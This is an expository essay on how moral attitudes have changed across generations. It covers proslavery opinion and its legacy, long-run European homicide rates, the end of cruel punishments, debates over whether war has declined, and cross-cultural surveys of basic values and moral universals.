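What Southerners published about slavery changed greatly, but their beliefs may have changed less. A mob burned abolitionist mail in Charleston in 1835, and several states made it a crime to circulate antislavery writing, so Southerners who privately doubted slavery had good reason to keep quiet. The historian Larry Tise found that most of the proslavery arguments of the 1830s were older, and that Northerners had made many of them. Still, a generation of white Southerners grew up hearing slavery defended as right by people whose grandparents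 had apologised for it.

### After abolition

Condemnation of slavery spread among governments well before every country had abolished it. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, dates a growing international consensus that slavery was a "crime against humanity" to the mid-1840s. Brazil did not abolish slavery until 1888, Saudi Arabia until 1962 and Mauritania until 1981. Mauritania did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007.

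The attitudes that went with slavery may have lasted longer where it was most common. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (2016), Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen compared white Southerners' answers in recent surveys with the share of their county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Where that share was higher, white people were more likely to be Republicans, to oppose affirmative action and to score high on racial resentment. The differences between typical counties are a few percentage points. Acharya and colleagues argue that after emancipation, white landowners in cotton areas needed cheap and obedient Black labour, and that families and local institutions passed on the attitudes that justified it.

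Acharya and colleagues found that white people's reactions to how many Black people live near them today explain little of the pattern, even though former plantation counties still have large Black populations. But neighbouring counties resemble each other in many ways, so they are not independent evidence, and the economist Morgan Kelly has shown that many studies of historical persistence look much weaker once this is taken into account. The racial resentment scale also partly measures conservatism. Even if the finding holds, it concerns views on race and policy, and white people in these counties don't want slavery back.

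Almost everyone now condemns slavery, but it has not ended. The International Labour Organization, the campaign group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. This is about seven times the number enslaved in the United States in 1860, but only 0.35% of the world's population, compared with 13% of the American population then. The comparison is loose because forced labour means work that people do against their will under threat of a penalty, while American slaves and their children were legally property. The modern figure also relies on surveys in some countries to estimate the number in others.

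### Counting words in old books

Computers can search far more text than any historian could read. Xie, Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. They had a set of embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999, based on English-language books. For each decade they calculated the average position of words for virtues and of words for vices, then measured how far "slavery" was from each. With *d* for distance, the estimated probability that a word is on the side of vice is:

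e^(−d(vice)) / (e^(−d(vice)) + e^(−d(virtue)))

The word "slavery" scored on the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s. It then moved towards vice over two centuries, with a sharp shift around the 1860s. The scoring method classified 90% of known virtue and vice words correctly for the 1990s, but its scores correlated at only 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant words are.

The direction of the drop agrees with other evidence, but its timing doesn't match British opinion. Britain had freed the enslaved people in its Caribbean colonies a generation before the 1860s. The drop may come from American books, or from "slavery" appearing more often beside words about war and death. Writers around 1800 also used "slavery" for political oppression of any kind. The study can't separate a change in moral judgement from a change in what authors wrote about.

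Counts of speeches have a similar weakness. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) classified 74% of positions on women's suffrage as supportive and 19% as opposed, yet women's suffrage took decades to become law. Figueroa and Fouka's word counts are more reliable because they compare groups of politicians in the same years, when the words meant much the same to everyone.

Researchers have also begun to train language models only on old text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, hope that such models will extend measures of attitudes back in time. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose, without training it on them, did not make it write in period style. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, let people talk to a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words)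 published before 1930, but state that this can't establish what a historical population believed.

*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, adds that written records are a biased sample and that models may understate the differences within them. A model trained on books from 1800 would learn about slavery from planters and abolitionists, but hardly at all from enslaved people.

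### How many generations did it take?

The number of generations abolition took depends on the dates chosen. The London abolition society was founded in 1787, and the British Caribbean reached full freedom 51 years later, in 1838, which is less than two 30-year generations. The Boston Review similarly says that the Atlantic slave trade ended within one human lifespan. But the British Emancipation Act of 1833 came 145 years after the Germantown protest, or nearly five generations, and Mauritania abolished slavery only in 1981, almost ten generations after the protest.

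These dates are certain, but they record laws and protests rather than public opinion. Nobody knows what share of Britons would have condemned slavery in 1750. If most approved of it, the campaigns changed their minds or their children's, but if most had never considered it, the campaigns helped them form an opinion by applying values they already had, as the Germantown Quakers did with the Golden Rule. Someone aged 20 in 1787 was 66 in 1833, so many people lived through the whole British campaign, and the change in attitudes can't have come only from younger generations replacing older ones.

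Estimates of how far opinion has moved depend heavily on how many people condemned slavery in 1750, which is unknown. As a hypothetical example, suppose 99% of people condemn it today. If 5% of free Britons did in 1750, opinion has moved by about 4.0 standard deviations. If 30% did, it has moved by about 2.9. Both shifts are very large and comparable to the 3.3 for American views of interracial marriage, but they took about nine generations instead of two. Either shift would be smaller if the 1750 population included the empire's enslaved people.

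## Has tolerance of violence fallen over the centuries?

No surveys show what medieval Europeans thought of killing, but judges, coroners and town clerks recorded homicides from the thirteenth century onwards. Homicide rates have fallen enormously since then. They can fall because people disapprove more of killing, but also because courts are stronger, weapons are scarcer or doctors save more victims. Records of punishment are better evidence of attitudes, because officials ordered mutilations and crowds chose to watch them. Counts of war dead are the weakest evidence, because a few leaders can start a war that most people don't want.

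### Homicide rates since the thirteenth century

In 1278 a panel of royal judges visited London and reviewed the homicides there since the last such visit, 25 years before. Their records list 145, or nearly six a year. If about 40,000 people lived in London, the annual rate was about 15 per 100,000. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner collected about 390 such estimates from more than ninety publications.

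Some of them count bodies, using the inquests that coroners held into suspicious deaths. Most count people charged in court, and others count suspects whom a town had banished. Eisner divided each number by an estimate of the local population and took simple averages for each region and period. For recent periods he used national statistics. The table gives homicides per 100,000 people a year, with an asterisk where he had fewer than five estimates:

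| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7* | 12* |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
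| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Across all regions, the average homicide rate fell from 32 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to 1.4 in the twentieth, a roughly 23-fold drop. The decline probably began in England and the Low Countries. Sweden followed quickly in the seventeenth century, but Italian rates dropped steeply only after the middle of the nineteenth. A widely used chart, Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026), takes all its pre-1950 figures from Eisner, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

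### How solid are the medieval figures?

Few medieval towns counted their inhabitants, so historians often have to rely on a tax list from a different decade. Newer population figures for Hertfordshire are nearly five times as high as the old ones and lower the county's homicide rate for the early seventeenth century from 17.4 to 3.6. Oxford's famous rate of 110 is based on only four years in the 1340s, in a town of about 6,000 people. The historian who calculated it left out two years with fewer killings because he thought their records incomplete. In Nuremberg, the medieval rate falls from about 20 to 7.5 if you include the years in which the town recorded other crimes but no homicides.

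Estimates of medieval homicide rates come out too high when they leave out years with few killings, and too low when records are missing. In Amsterdam, perhaps only one homicide in ten led to a trial. Eisner argues that faulty population figures can't account for a decline of tenfold to fiftyfold. This argument defends the overall decline well, but errors of this size could easily change when the decline appears to begin.

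England's early fall, from 23 to 7, is especially doubtful. *AHSV Civilization Thesis*, a supplement to Randolph Roth's book *American Homicide*, calls it an artefact of the sources. The medieval rates come from rolls that covered all suspicious deaths, whereas Eisner's sixteenth-century rates mostly count people indicted in court and so omit killers who escaped. The supplement also finds waves rather than a steady decline. Most European series rose in the late sixteenth century and fell in the mid or late seventeenth.

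A long series from one place is more reliable. In Kent, homicide indictments fell about tenfold between 1560 and 1985, from 3–6 per 100,000 people to 0.3–0.7. Some historians who reject the medieval figures still accept that violence declined in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

Modern medicine makes the fall in violence look larger than it was. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and a modern hospital could save most of them. If all of them would survive today, a medieval homicide rate of 32 is comparable to a modern rate of 16, and the fall to 1.4 is about 11-fold instead of 23-fold. But doctors could do little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, so medicine can't explain the earlier declines in Kent or Sweden.

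### The rise after 1950

Homicide in Western Europe reached its lowest known level around 1950, at 0.4 to 0.6 per 100,000. By the early 1990s it had roughly doubled, although doctors were saving more of the wounded. Recorded assaults and robberies rose much more steeply. Eisner's *Modernity Strikes Back?* attributes both the long decline and this rise mainly to changes in how often men fought each other in public. Homicide rates in most of Western Europe have since fallen again, to around 1 per 100,000.

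*Government Legitimacy, Social Solidarity, and American Homicide in Historical Perspective* (Roth, 2024) reports that homicide rates in the United States fell or held steady for over twenty years, then rose in 2015. They jumped in 2020. By 2025 the rate had fallen to 4.1 per 100,000, the lowest since 1956, according to FBI figures reported in KSL's *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026).

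### Torture, the scaffold and the bull ring

European governments gave up most of their cruellest punishments between about 1750 and 1870:

| Practice | When it ended |
|---|---|
| Torture to obtain confessions | Prussia 1754, Austria 1776, France 1780–1788 |
| Burning women at the stake | Britain 1790 |
| Breaking on the wheel | France 1791; last used in Prussia in 1841 |
| Cutting off the hand of someone who killed a parent | France 1791, restored 1810, ended 1832 |
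| Hanging dead criminals in chains | England 1834 |
| Bull-baiting, bear-baiting and cockfighting | England and Wales 1835 |
| Public executions | Britain 1868; last held in the United States in 1936 and in France in 1939 |

The dates when states abolished torture are more certain than any medieval homicide rate, but the states' motives were mixed. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, attacked torture in 1764 as cruel and unreliable. The legal historian John Langbein argues that a change in the rules of evidence mattered more. Continental courts had needed a confession or two eyewitnesses to impose a death sentence, so they tortured suspects to get confessions. Once judges could impose lesser sentences on circumstantial evidence, they had less use for torture.

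England had about 50 capital offences in 1688 and more than 200 by the early nineteenth century, many of them thefts. By 1861 only four were left. Courts were less severe than the statutes, which, if taken as a measure of tolerance, would mean that the English became far crueller for a century and then far milder within two generations. Between 1770 and 1830, judges in England and Wales passed about 35,000 death sentences, but only about 7,000 people were hanged. Jurors often undervalued stolen goods to save a thief from hanging.

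The end of public executions is weak evidence that the public had lost interest in them. About 40,000 people came to a London hanging in 1840, and about 20,000 to the last public hanging in the United States. Britain's Parliament moved executions inside prisons partly because it disliked the behaviour of the crowds. Some rulers had reduced the pain of executions but kept the spectacle. In 1749, for example, Frederick II of Prussia ordered executioners to strangle prisoners secretly before breaking them on the wheel.

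A Victorian writer in *Psychological Quarterly Retrospect* argued that the "common consent" that once put up the gibbets had later taken them down. The writer clearly found such displays repulsive, but laws can change without common consent. Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965, when polls showed that most Britons wanted to keep it. In the British Social Attitudes survey, support for the death penalty was still about 75% in 1986 and first fell below half in 2014, when it was 48%. That shift of about 0.7 standard deviations took 28 years and came long after the last hanging.

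Animal baiting also shows how selective a ban can be. The House of Commons rejected a ban on bull-baiting by 43 votes to 41 in 1800 and by 64 to 51 in 1802. William Windham, who led the opposition, complained that the reformers wanted to take away the sports of the poor while gentlemen kept hunting. Parliament passed a ban in 1835, but hunting foxes with hounds stayed legal in England and Wales until 2005.

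### When courts began to set violence apart

London's central criminal court, the Old Bailey, published accounts of its trials for more than two centuries. Klingenstein, Hitchcock and DeDeo (2014), in *The civilizing process in London’s Old Bailey*, used 150 years of testimony from these accounts to find out when violent crime became a category of its own. They grouped words into sets of synonyms and compared how often each set came up in trials for violent and non-violent offences.

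Their measure works as follows. Let P be the mix of synonym sets in violent trials, Q the mix in the others, and M the average of the two. H is the entropy of a mix, meaning how uncertain one is about which set the next word will come from. The difference between the two kinds of trial, in bits per word, is:

H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The result is 0 if the two kinds of trial use the same mix of words and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose that words for injury make up 10% of the testimony in trials for violent crimes and 2% in the others, and that the rest of the testimony is alike. The difference would be about 0.02 bits. A listener could infer very little about the charge from one word, but could usually tell whether it was violent from a few hundred.

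In the late eighteenth century, the two kinds of trial were almost indistinguishable by this measure. From around 1800 they steadily diverged. Nautilus' *When Theft Was Worse Than Murder* illustrates the older outlook with the case of John Randal, who was tried in 1674 for stealing silver plate and killing his housekeeper, and whose court record lists the theft first.

Some of this trend may reflect changes in the courts. Police officers, lawyers and medical witnesses became more common in trials during the nineteenth century, and they brought their own vocabulary. Klingenstein and colleagues tried to separate such bureaucratic changes from wider cultural ones. Their measure also doesn't show whether people came to see violence as worse, only that they talked about it differently from theft. *‘One of the Best Fathers until He Went Out of His Mind’*, a study of fathers who killed their children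 between 1864 and 1900, provides better evidence on that point. Victorian judges condemned violence as unmanly, and the study finds that working-class and middle-class people were intolerant of men who abused women or children.

### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence, including war, has declined over long stretches of history. His evidence included the rarity of wars between great powers since 1945 and a fall in war deaths as a share of the world's population.

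The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb object that a few very large wars account for most deaths, so several quiet decades are very weak evidence of a decline in violence. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they find no visible trend in the number of conflicts over the last 500 years. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that future conflicts will kill, on average, about three times as many people as the historical average suggests, because the record probably doesn't yet include the worst possible conflicts.

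The peace since 1945 is more surprising if great wars used to be frequent. If they broke out at random, once a century on average, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one would be e^(−0.81), or 44%, and the peace would need no special explanation. If they broke out every 25 years on average, the chance would be only 4%.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. His *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that a model with no trend fits them very well, although opposing trends could be cancelling each other out. In 2018 he calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, measured how often states used force against each other relative to their opportunities to do so. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he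 found no general decline in this rate before the end of the Cold War, and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

Other researchers have found a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several studies that place a break in the size of wars around 1950, one of which also points to 1965. The choice of date is a weakness, because searching a long record for a break makes it more likely that researchers will find one by chance. Pinker replied to Taleb in 2012 that he had never called a catastrophic war impossible. He said his book discusses the statistics of very large wars and describes a past decline without promising that it will last. His reply answers the charge of reckless forecasting, but not the charge that the decline may be luck. The critics haven't shown that nothing changed, since a test that can't detect a decline without another century of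 peace will miss most real declines.

Recent counts of armed conflict have risen. *UCDP* (2026), a report from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025, 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives more than 255,000 deaths, using the same programme's data. Either total is roughly 3 deaths per 100,000 people, in a world population of about 8.2 billion. The Second World War killed over 400 per 100,000 a year, but that figure includes deaths from famine and disease, which the Uppsala counts mostly leave out.

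Even a proven decline in war would be poor evidence of changed values, because governments may avoid war out of fear of nuclear weapons or fight their wars elsewhere. Big Think's *Is Humanity Getting Less Violent?* (2014) quotes the philosopher John Gray's objection to Steven Pinker that rich societies "exported their conflicts" much as they exported their pollution.

### Self-restraint, stronger states or a different idea of honour?

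The sociologist Norbert Elias gave the best-known explanation of the fall in everyday violence. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), he argued that Europeans gradually learned to control themselves. Kings took the use of force away from the knights, who then had to win favour at court through good manners. Trade made people depend on more strangers, so they did better by planning ahead than by losing their tempers. Restraint that was first imposed from outside became a habit, which spread from the nobility to everyone else.

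Eisner's evidence fits part of this. In Venice between 1324 and 1406, nobles made up 4% of the population but 18% of recorded violent offenders. In Amsterdam, wealthy citizens gave up violence after 1620 while poorer men kept fighting with knives. Today serious violence is concentrated among the disadvantaged. But self-restraint isn't quite a value, since a man who has learned to keep his temper may still think an insult deserves a stabbing.

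The way courts treated killings over honour is better evidence that values changed. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen fatally stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter". Oechen paid a fine to the dead man's family and went on living a respectable life. Between about 1480 and 1530, Zurich's courts and politicians fought over this doctrine, and the peace of the town eventually took priority over a man's right to defend his honour. Courts elsewhere in Europe also began to punish killings that they had once helped families to settle.

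The victims changed in a way that fits a decline of honour. Women were about 7% of homicide victims in the thirteenth to sixteenth centuries and 27% in the eighteenth, while the overall rate fell from about 30 to about 3 per 100,000 inhabitants. Killings of men therefore fell about 13-fold, from 28 to 2.2, while killings of women fell less than threefold, from 2.1 to 0.8. If people had simply come to value human life more, one would expect a more even fall. These figures come from only about thirty local estimates.

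Stronger states and policing explain less of the decline in violence than one might expect. Some Italian cities had one police officer for every 145 inhabitants and stayed violent, while England became peaceful with a small bureaucracy and few soldiers. Eisner suggests that trust in the state matters more than its power to coerce. Roth's work on colonial New England supports him. Homicide among the colonists fell from over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637 to about one by the end of the eighteenth century. Roth links a sudden drop during this period to Protestant and racial solidarity. Courts and policing had not improved, but the colonists had united in wars against Native Americans and the French, so the drop in killings among them did not mean they had rejected violence in general.

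Incentives affect violence too. Another Victorian article, also headed *Psychological Quarterly Retrospect*, argues that criminals became less murderous once theft no longer carried the death penalty, because a thief who already faced hanging had lost nothing by killing a witness.

Homicide rates can also change too quickly for a slow change in character to explain. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *What Do Historians Have to Say About Violence?*, Athens was the murder capital of the Western world in 1890, when large numbers of poor young men were moving there, but by 1920 it had one of the lowest rates of any city. Violence also rose in Western Europe during the prosperous decades after 1960, so wealth does not reliably bring peace. Scandinavia's homicide rate doubled in roughly the period when Swedes stopped believing in corporal punishment for children, so conduct and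 attitudes moved in opposite directions.

Germany is the hardest case for inferring values from homicide rates. Its homicide rate was low in the early twentieth century, yet the German state went on to murder millions of people. *Forced to Live*, an article on the force-feeding of political prisoners, notes that Elias did not rank societies on a scale of progress, and that he used the Third Reich to show how contradictory civilising processes can be.

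In *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), edited by Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale, historians accuse Steven Pinker of defining violence too narrowly, treating weak medieval numbers as fact and idealising the Enlightenment. Caroline Elkins describes the violence Britain used to hold its empire in the twentieth century, while it was peaceful at home. Joanna Bourke argues that sexual violence doesn't fit Pinker's account of decline. Sexual violence is hard to count over time, because English law did not recognise rape within marriage until 1991. Homicide still fell, but these objections make it risky to treat that fall as a measure of how much violence people tolerated against outsiders or in private.

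Even if changed values caused the whole fall in homicide, the shift in the average person could have been modest. Suppose that the inclination to kill follows a bell curve and that everyone above a fixed threshold kills one person a year. For killings to fall from 32 to 1.4 per 100,000 people, the average then has to move by only about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.6 after the correction for medicine. American opinion on same-sex marriage moved further in 26 years. The calculation depends on the extreme tail of the bell curve, whose shape nobody can check, and the threshold surely moved as weapons, drink and policing changed. But killers were a tiny minority even in the fourteenth century, so a 23-fold fall in their share of the population is compatible with a small change in everyone else.

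## Which values have stayed the same across generations?

Homicide can fall a lot even if most people's values change only a little, and some large changes in opinion may also involve only small changes in values. To find out whether people care more or less than they used to about broad values such as kindness, order or success, researchers have to ask about those values directly.

The main series of such surveys in Europe began only in 2002, so the evidence about earlier generations is mostly indirect. If people in very different societies, or people born fifty years apart, give a value the same importance, the conditions that differ between them have probably not affected it much.

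### Ten basic values

According to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), most studies give a piecemeal picture of values because they lack a questionnaire based on a general theory. It recommends the theory of Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes ten values that he says people in all cultures recognise. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, ranked them by average importance among adults in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 and college students in 54:

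| Value | What it covers | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people one is close to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | 2–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Justice, equality and tolerance for everyone | 2–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Self-restraint and obeying norms | 5 | 5 | 6 |
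| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and adventure | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Wealth, status and control over others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the questionnaire behind these ranks, people rate more than fifty items as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Researchers average the ratings for each value's items. Because some populations give high ratings to everything, Schwartz and Bardi also adjust each sample so its overall average is 4.

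In a shorter questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who wants adventure and an exciting life, and say how similar they are to each one. The European Social Survey uses 21 such descriptions. The sixth round of the World Values Survey (WVS) used only one for each value.

Some of the ten values conflict. People who give great weight to novelty and independence tend to give less to security, conformity and tradition. Researchers call the two ends of this dimension "openness to change" and "conservation". A second dimension runs from power and achievement ("self-enhancement") to benevolence and universalism ("self-transcendence").

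### How much agreement does a shared ranking show?

Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten ratings with the average ratings of the other nations. Among the adult samples, the mean correlation was 0.92, and the lowest, for Chile, was 0.80. The adult samples were uneven. China's consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, and South Africa's consisted of employed white people in one town. But the samples of teachers and students gave similar results.

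Black African teachers and students were the main exception. They put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The African samples agreed closely with one another, so their answers seem to reflect a different ranking rather than carelessness, although the data from Namibia, Nigeria and Uganda were less reliable than most.

Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that benevolence comes first because families and other close groups can't function without cooperation, and that power comes last because pursuing it threatens that cooperation. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries already ranked values in roughly the same order as adults.

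People may also rate benevolence highly because they know they ought to. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who are keen to look good don't rate values as more important than other people do. That comparison can't detect exaggeration that everyone shares. But Schwartz and Bardi also cite studies in about twenty countries that linked the ratings to voting, career choices and other behaviour, so the ratings reflect more than a wish to look good.

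A high correlation between rankings still leaves room for large differences. The teachers' and students' ratings correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. The following made-up ratings show how far two generations could move apart:

| Value | Older generation | Younger generation |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Self-direction | 4.4 | 4.8 |
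| Universalism | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Security | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Conformity | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Achievement | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Hedonism | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Stimulation | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Tradition | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Power | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Six of the ten values here have moved by 0.4 points. If individuals' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, each shift would be half a standard deviation, nearly as large as the fall in the share of Americans who put obedience first for children. Self-direction has overtaken benevolence, and conformity has dropped from fifth place to seventh. Yet the two columns correlate at 0.92, the same as the average Schwartz and Bardi found between nations. The shared ranking is good evidence that people nearly everywhere put kindness above power, but it can't show that the values in between haven't moved.

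### What an overlap of 84% means

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared differences between countries with differences among individuals, using three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values. Conformity was the only value that looked like a good marker of a country's culture. It is also the value closest to obedience, which has changed markedly between generations in Britain and the United States.

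Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, express similarity as an overlap. Draw the answers of two groups as bell curves on the same axis, and the overlap is the share of the area under one curve that also lies under the other. If the averages are *d* standard deviations apart and the curves are equally wide, it is:

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. They compared 86,272 people from the sixth round of the WVS on 22 measures, including the ten values, trust and moral attitudes. The average overlap was 84% between two countries and 96% between two age groups. The formula puts these results on the same scale as the changes in American opinion:

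| Groups compared | Gap in standard deviations | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two age groups, average of 22 measures | 0.1 | 96% |
| Two countries, average of 22 measures | 0.4 | 84% |
| People born by 1946 and after 1990, on stimulation | 0.9 | 65% |
| Americans in 1996 and 2022, on same-sex marriage | 1.2 | 55% |
| Americans in 1958 and 2021, on interracial marriage | 3.3 | 10% |
| Pakistan and the most permissive country, on sexual morality | 3.8 | 6% |

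Hanel and colleagues call two groups more similar than different if they overlap by more than half and their median answers lie less than half the scale apart. American opinion on same-sex marriage would pass the first test, even though support grew from a minority to a large majority. If support rises from 40% to 60%, the overlap is still 80%, but the rise is enough to change the law. Overlap is a good measure of how likely two individuals from different groups are to resemble each other, but a poor guide to how differently the groups will vote.

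In their data, two countries differed by 0.39 standard deviations on average. If national averages follow a bell curve, roughly 11% of the variance lies between countries and the other 89% between people in the same country. The same calculation gives less than 1% for age groups. Hout found that birth cohort and survey year together explained about 3% of the variance in a typical American attitude.

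The 96% overlap between age groups somewhat overstates how similar generations are. It averages all pairs of the ten groups, including neighbours born only a few years apart. If the groups were evenly spaced, the oldest and youngest would differ by about 0.25 standard deviations and overlap by 90%. Hanel and colleagues also pooled all 60 countries, so each age group contained both Swedes and Pakistanis, which widens the spread within each group and increases the overlap. The data come from a single survey round, so they can't separate the effects of age and birth cohort.

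### Do individuals keep their values?

If people settle their values in youth, they should give much the same answers years later. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), using 183 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) that the same people were asked three times, two years apart.

The test compares how well people's first and second answers predict their third. If someone changed their mind between the first two interviews, the second answer should be the better predictor. If they have a settled view and their answers fluctuate around it, both should predict the third equally well. The results were mixed, but for most questions they fitted settled views better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

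This can be reconciled with the evidence that most of the change in views of same-sex relations came from people changing their minds. Same-sex marriage was a high-profile issue, and the yearly change was small. A cohort whose average moves by 0.36 standard deviations a decade moves by 0.14 in four years, which is hard to detect in noisy answers. The test also mainly detects people who change relative to others. If everyone moved by the same amount, their earlier answers would still predict their later ones.

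The few studies that have followed people's basic values also found limited change. Dobewall and colleagues describe one that tracked Italians from age 20 to 28. Conservation values rose strongly, achievement became less important and openness stayed level, though none of the average changes was large. A two-year study of Australian adults found that only hedonism had risen.

Surveys of successive samples suggest a similar pattern. Dobewall and colleagues found that most European cohorts gave more weight to self-transcendence, relative to self-enhancement, as they moved from late adolescence to young adulthood. After middle age, this shift nearly stopped in Eastern Europe and was weak in southern Europe. A generation's values in its late teens therefore don't reliably predict its values at 40.

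In Lithuania, such changes are difficult to separate from the effects of history. In *Between Past and Present* (2025), Mockaitis, Kumpikaitė-Valiūnienė and colleagues analysed 11,199 answers from six rounds of the European Social Survey between 2010 and 2020. They divided respondents into four generations by the political conditions they grew up in. The youngest generation, which had no memory of the Soviet Union, became more conservative, less open to change, more self-transcending and less self-enhancing over the decade. Mockaitis and colleagues think this generation was especially sensitive to economic insecurity and mass emigration.

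Ageing could explain part of the result, because the oldest members of this generation went from about 20 to about 30 during the study, and the changes resemble those in Italy and the rest of Europe at that age. Emigration could also have changed the average. About 1.1 million people left Lithuania between 1990 and 2020, and if more adventurous people were more likely to leave, the average would have become more conservative even if nobody's values had changed.

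Mockaitis and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which values changed most in countries with political and economic upheaval and least in established democracies. Welzel's index rises most clearly in those democracies, so whether a country's values appear stable depends partly on which values researchers measure.

### Moral rules found in sixty societies

Surveys can't reach societies that disappeared or changed before pollsters arrived, but anthropologists described many of them. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched such descriptions for 60 societies chosen to represent different parts of the world. Their theory holds that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

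- helping kin
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting others' property

The researchers coded each relevant passage by whether people in that society considered the behaviour good or bad. People considered it good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could be admirable because it showed that a man wasn't afraid of them.

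The passages didn't mention all seven behaviours for every society. That may reflect what anthropologists chose to write down, so a missing mention is not evidence that people disapproved. *Moral universals* (2024), by Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry, extended the search to 256 societies by computer. It used a dictionary of words associated with each behaviour and again found most of the seven behaviours in most societies and in every region. A computer can search far more text than human coders can read, but word counts are weaker evidence of approval, since a passage can mention bravery without praising it.

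These results make it unlikely that any generation regarded courage or loyalty to kin as bad in general. But the list doesn't specify whom people must help or what they should do when two duties conflict. Giving a job to a cousin helps kin but may be unfair to a better candidate, and the thief on Chuuk showed courage by stealing. A slave-owning society could approve of all seven behaviours. British slave-owners even used respect for property to argue for compensation, and Parliament accepted the argument.

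### Old differences that survive change

Differences between societies may persist across generations even when their values change. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the Danish economist Ester Boserup's idea that plough societies came to see the home as the natural place for women, and that this belief lasted after people stopped farming. Ploughing requires upper-body strength, so it gave men an advantage in farming, while women could do more of the work where people used hoes or digging sticks.

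Alesina and colleagues linked records of traditional farming to the ancestry of modern populations. Where people's ancestors used the plough, fewer women now work outside the home and people are less supportive of gender equality. To check that existing gender roles hadn't influenced the choice of tools, they compared places suited to crops that benefit from the plough, such as wheat, with places suited to crops that benefit less, such as millet. They found the same pattern among children of immigrants living in the same country, which suggests that families pass on part of the difference.

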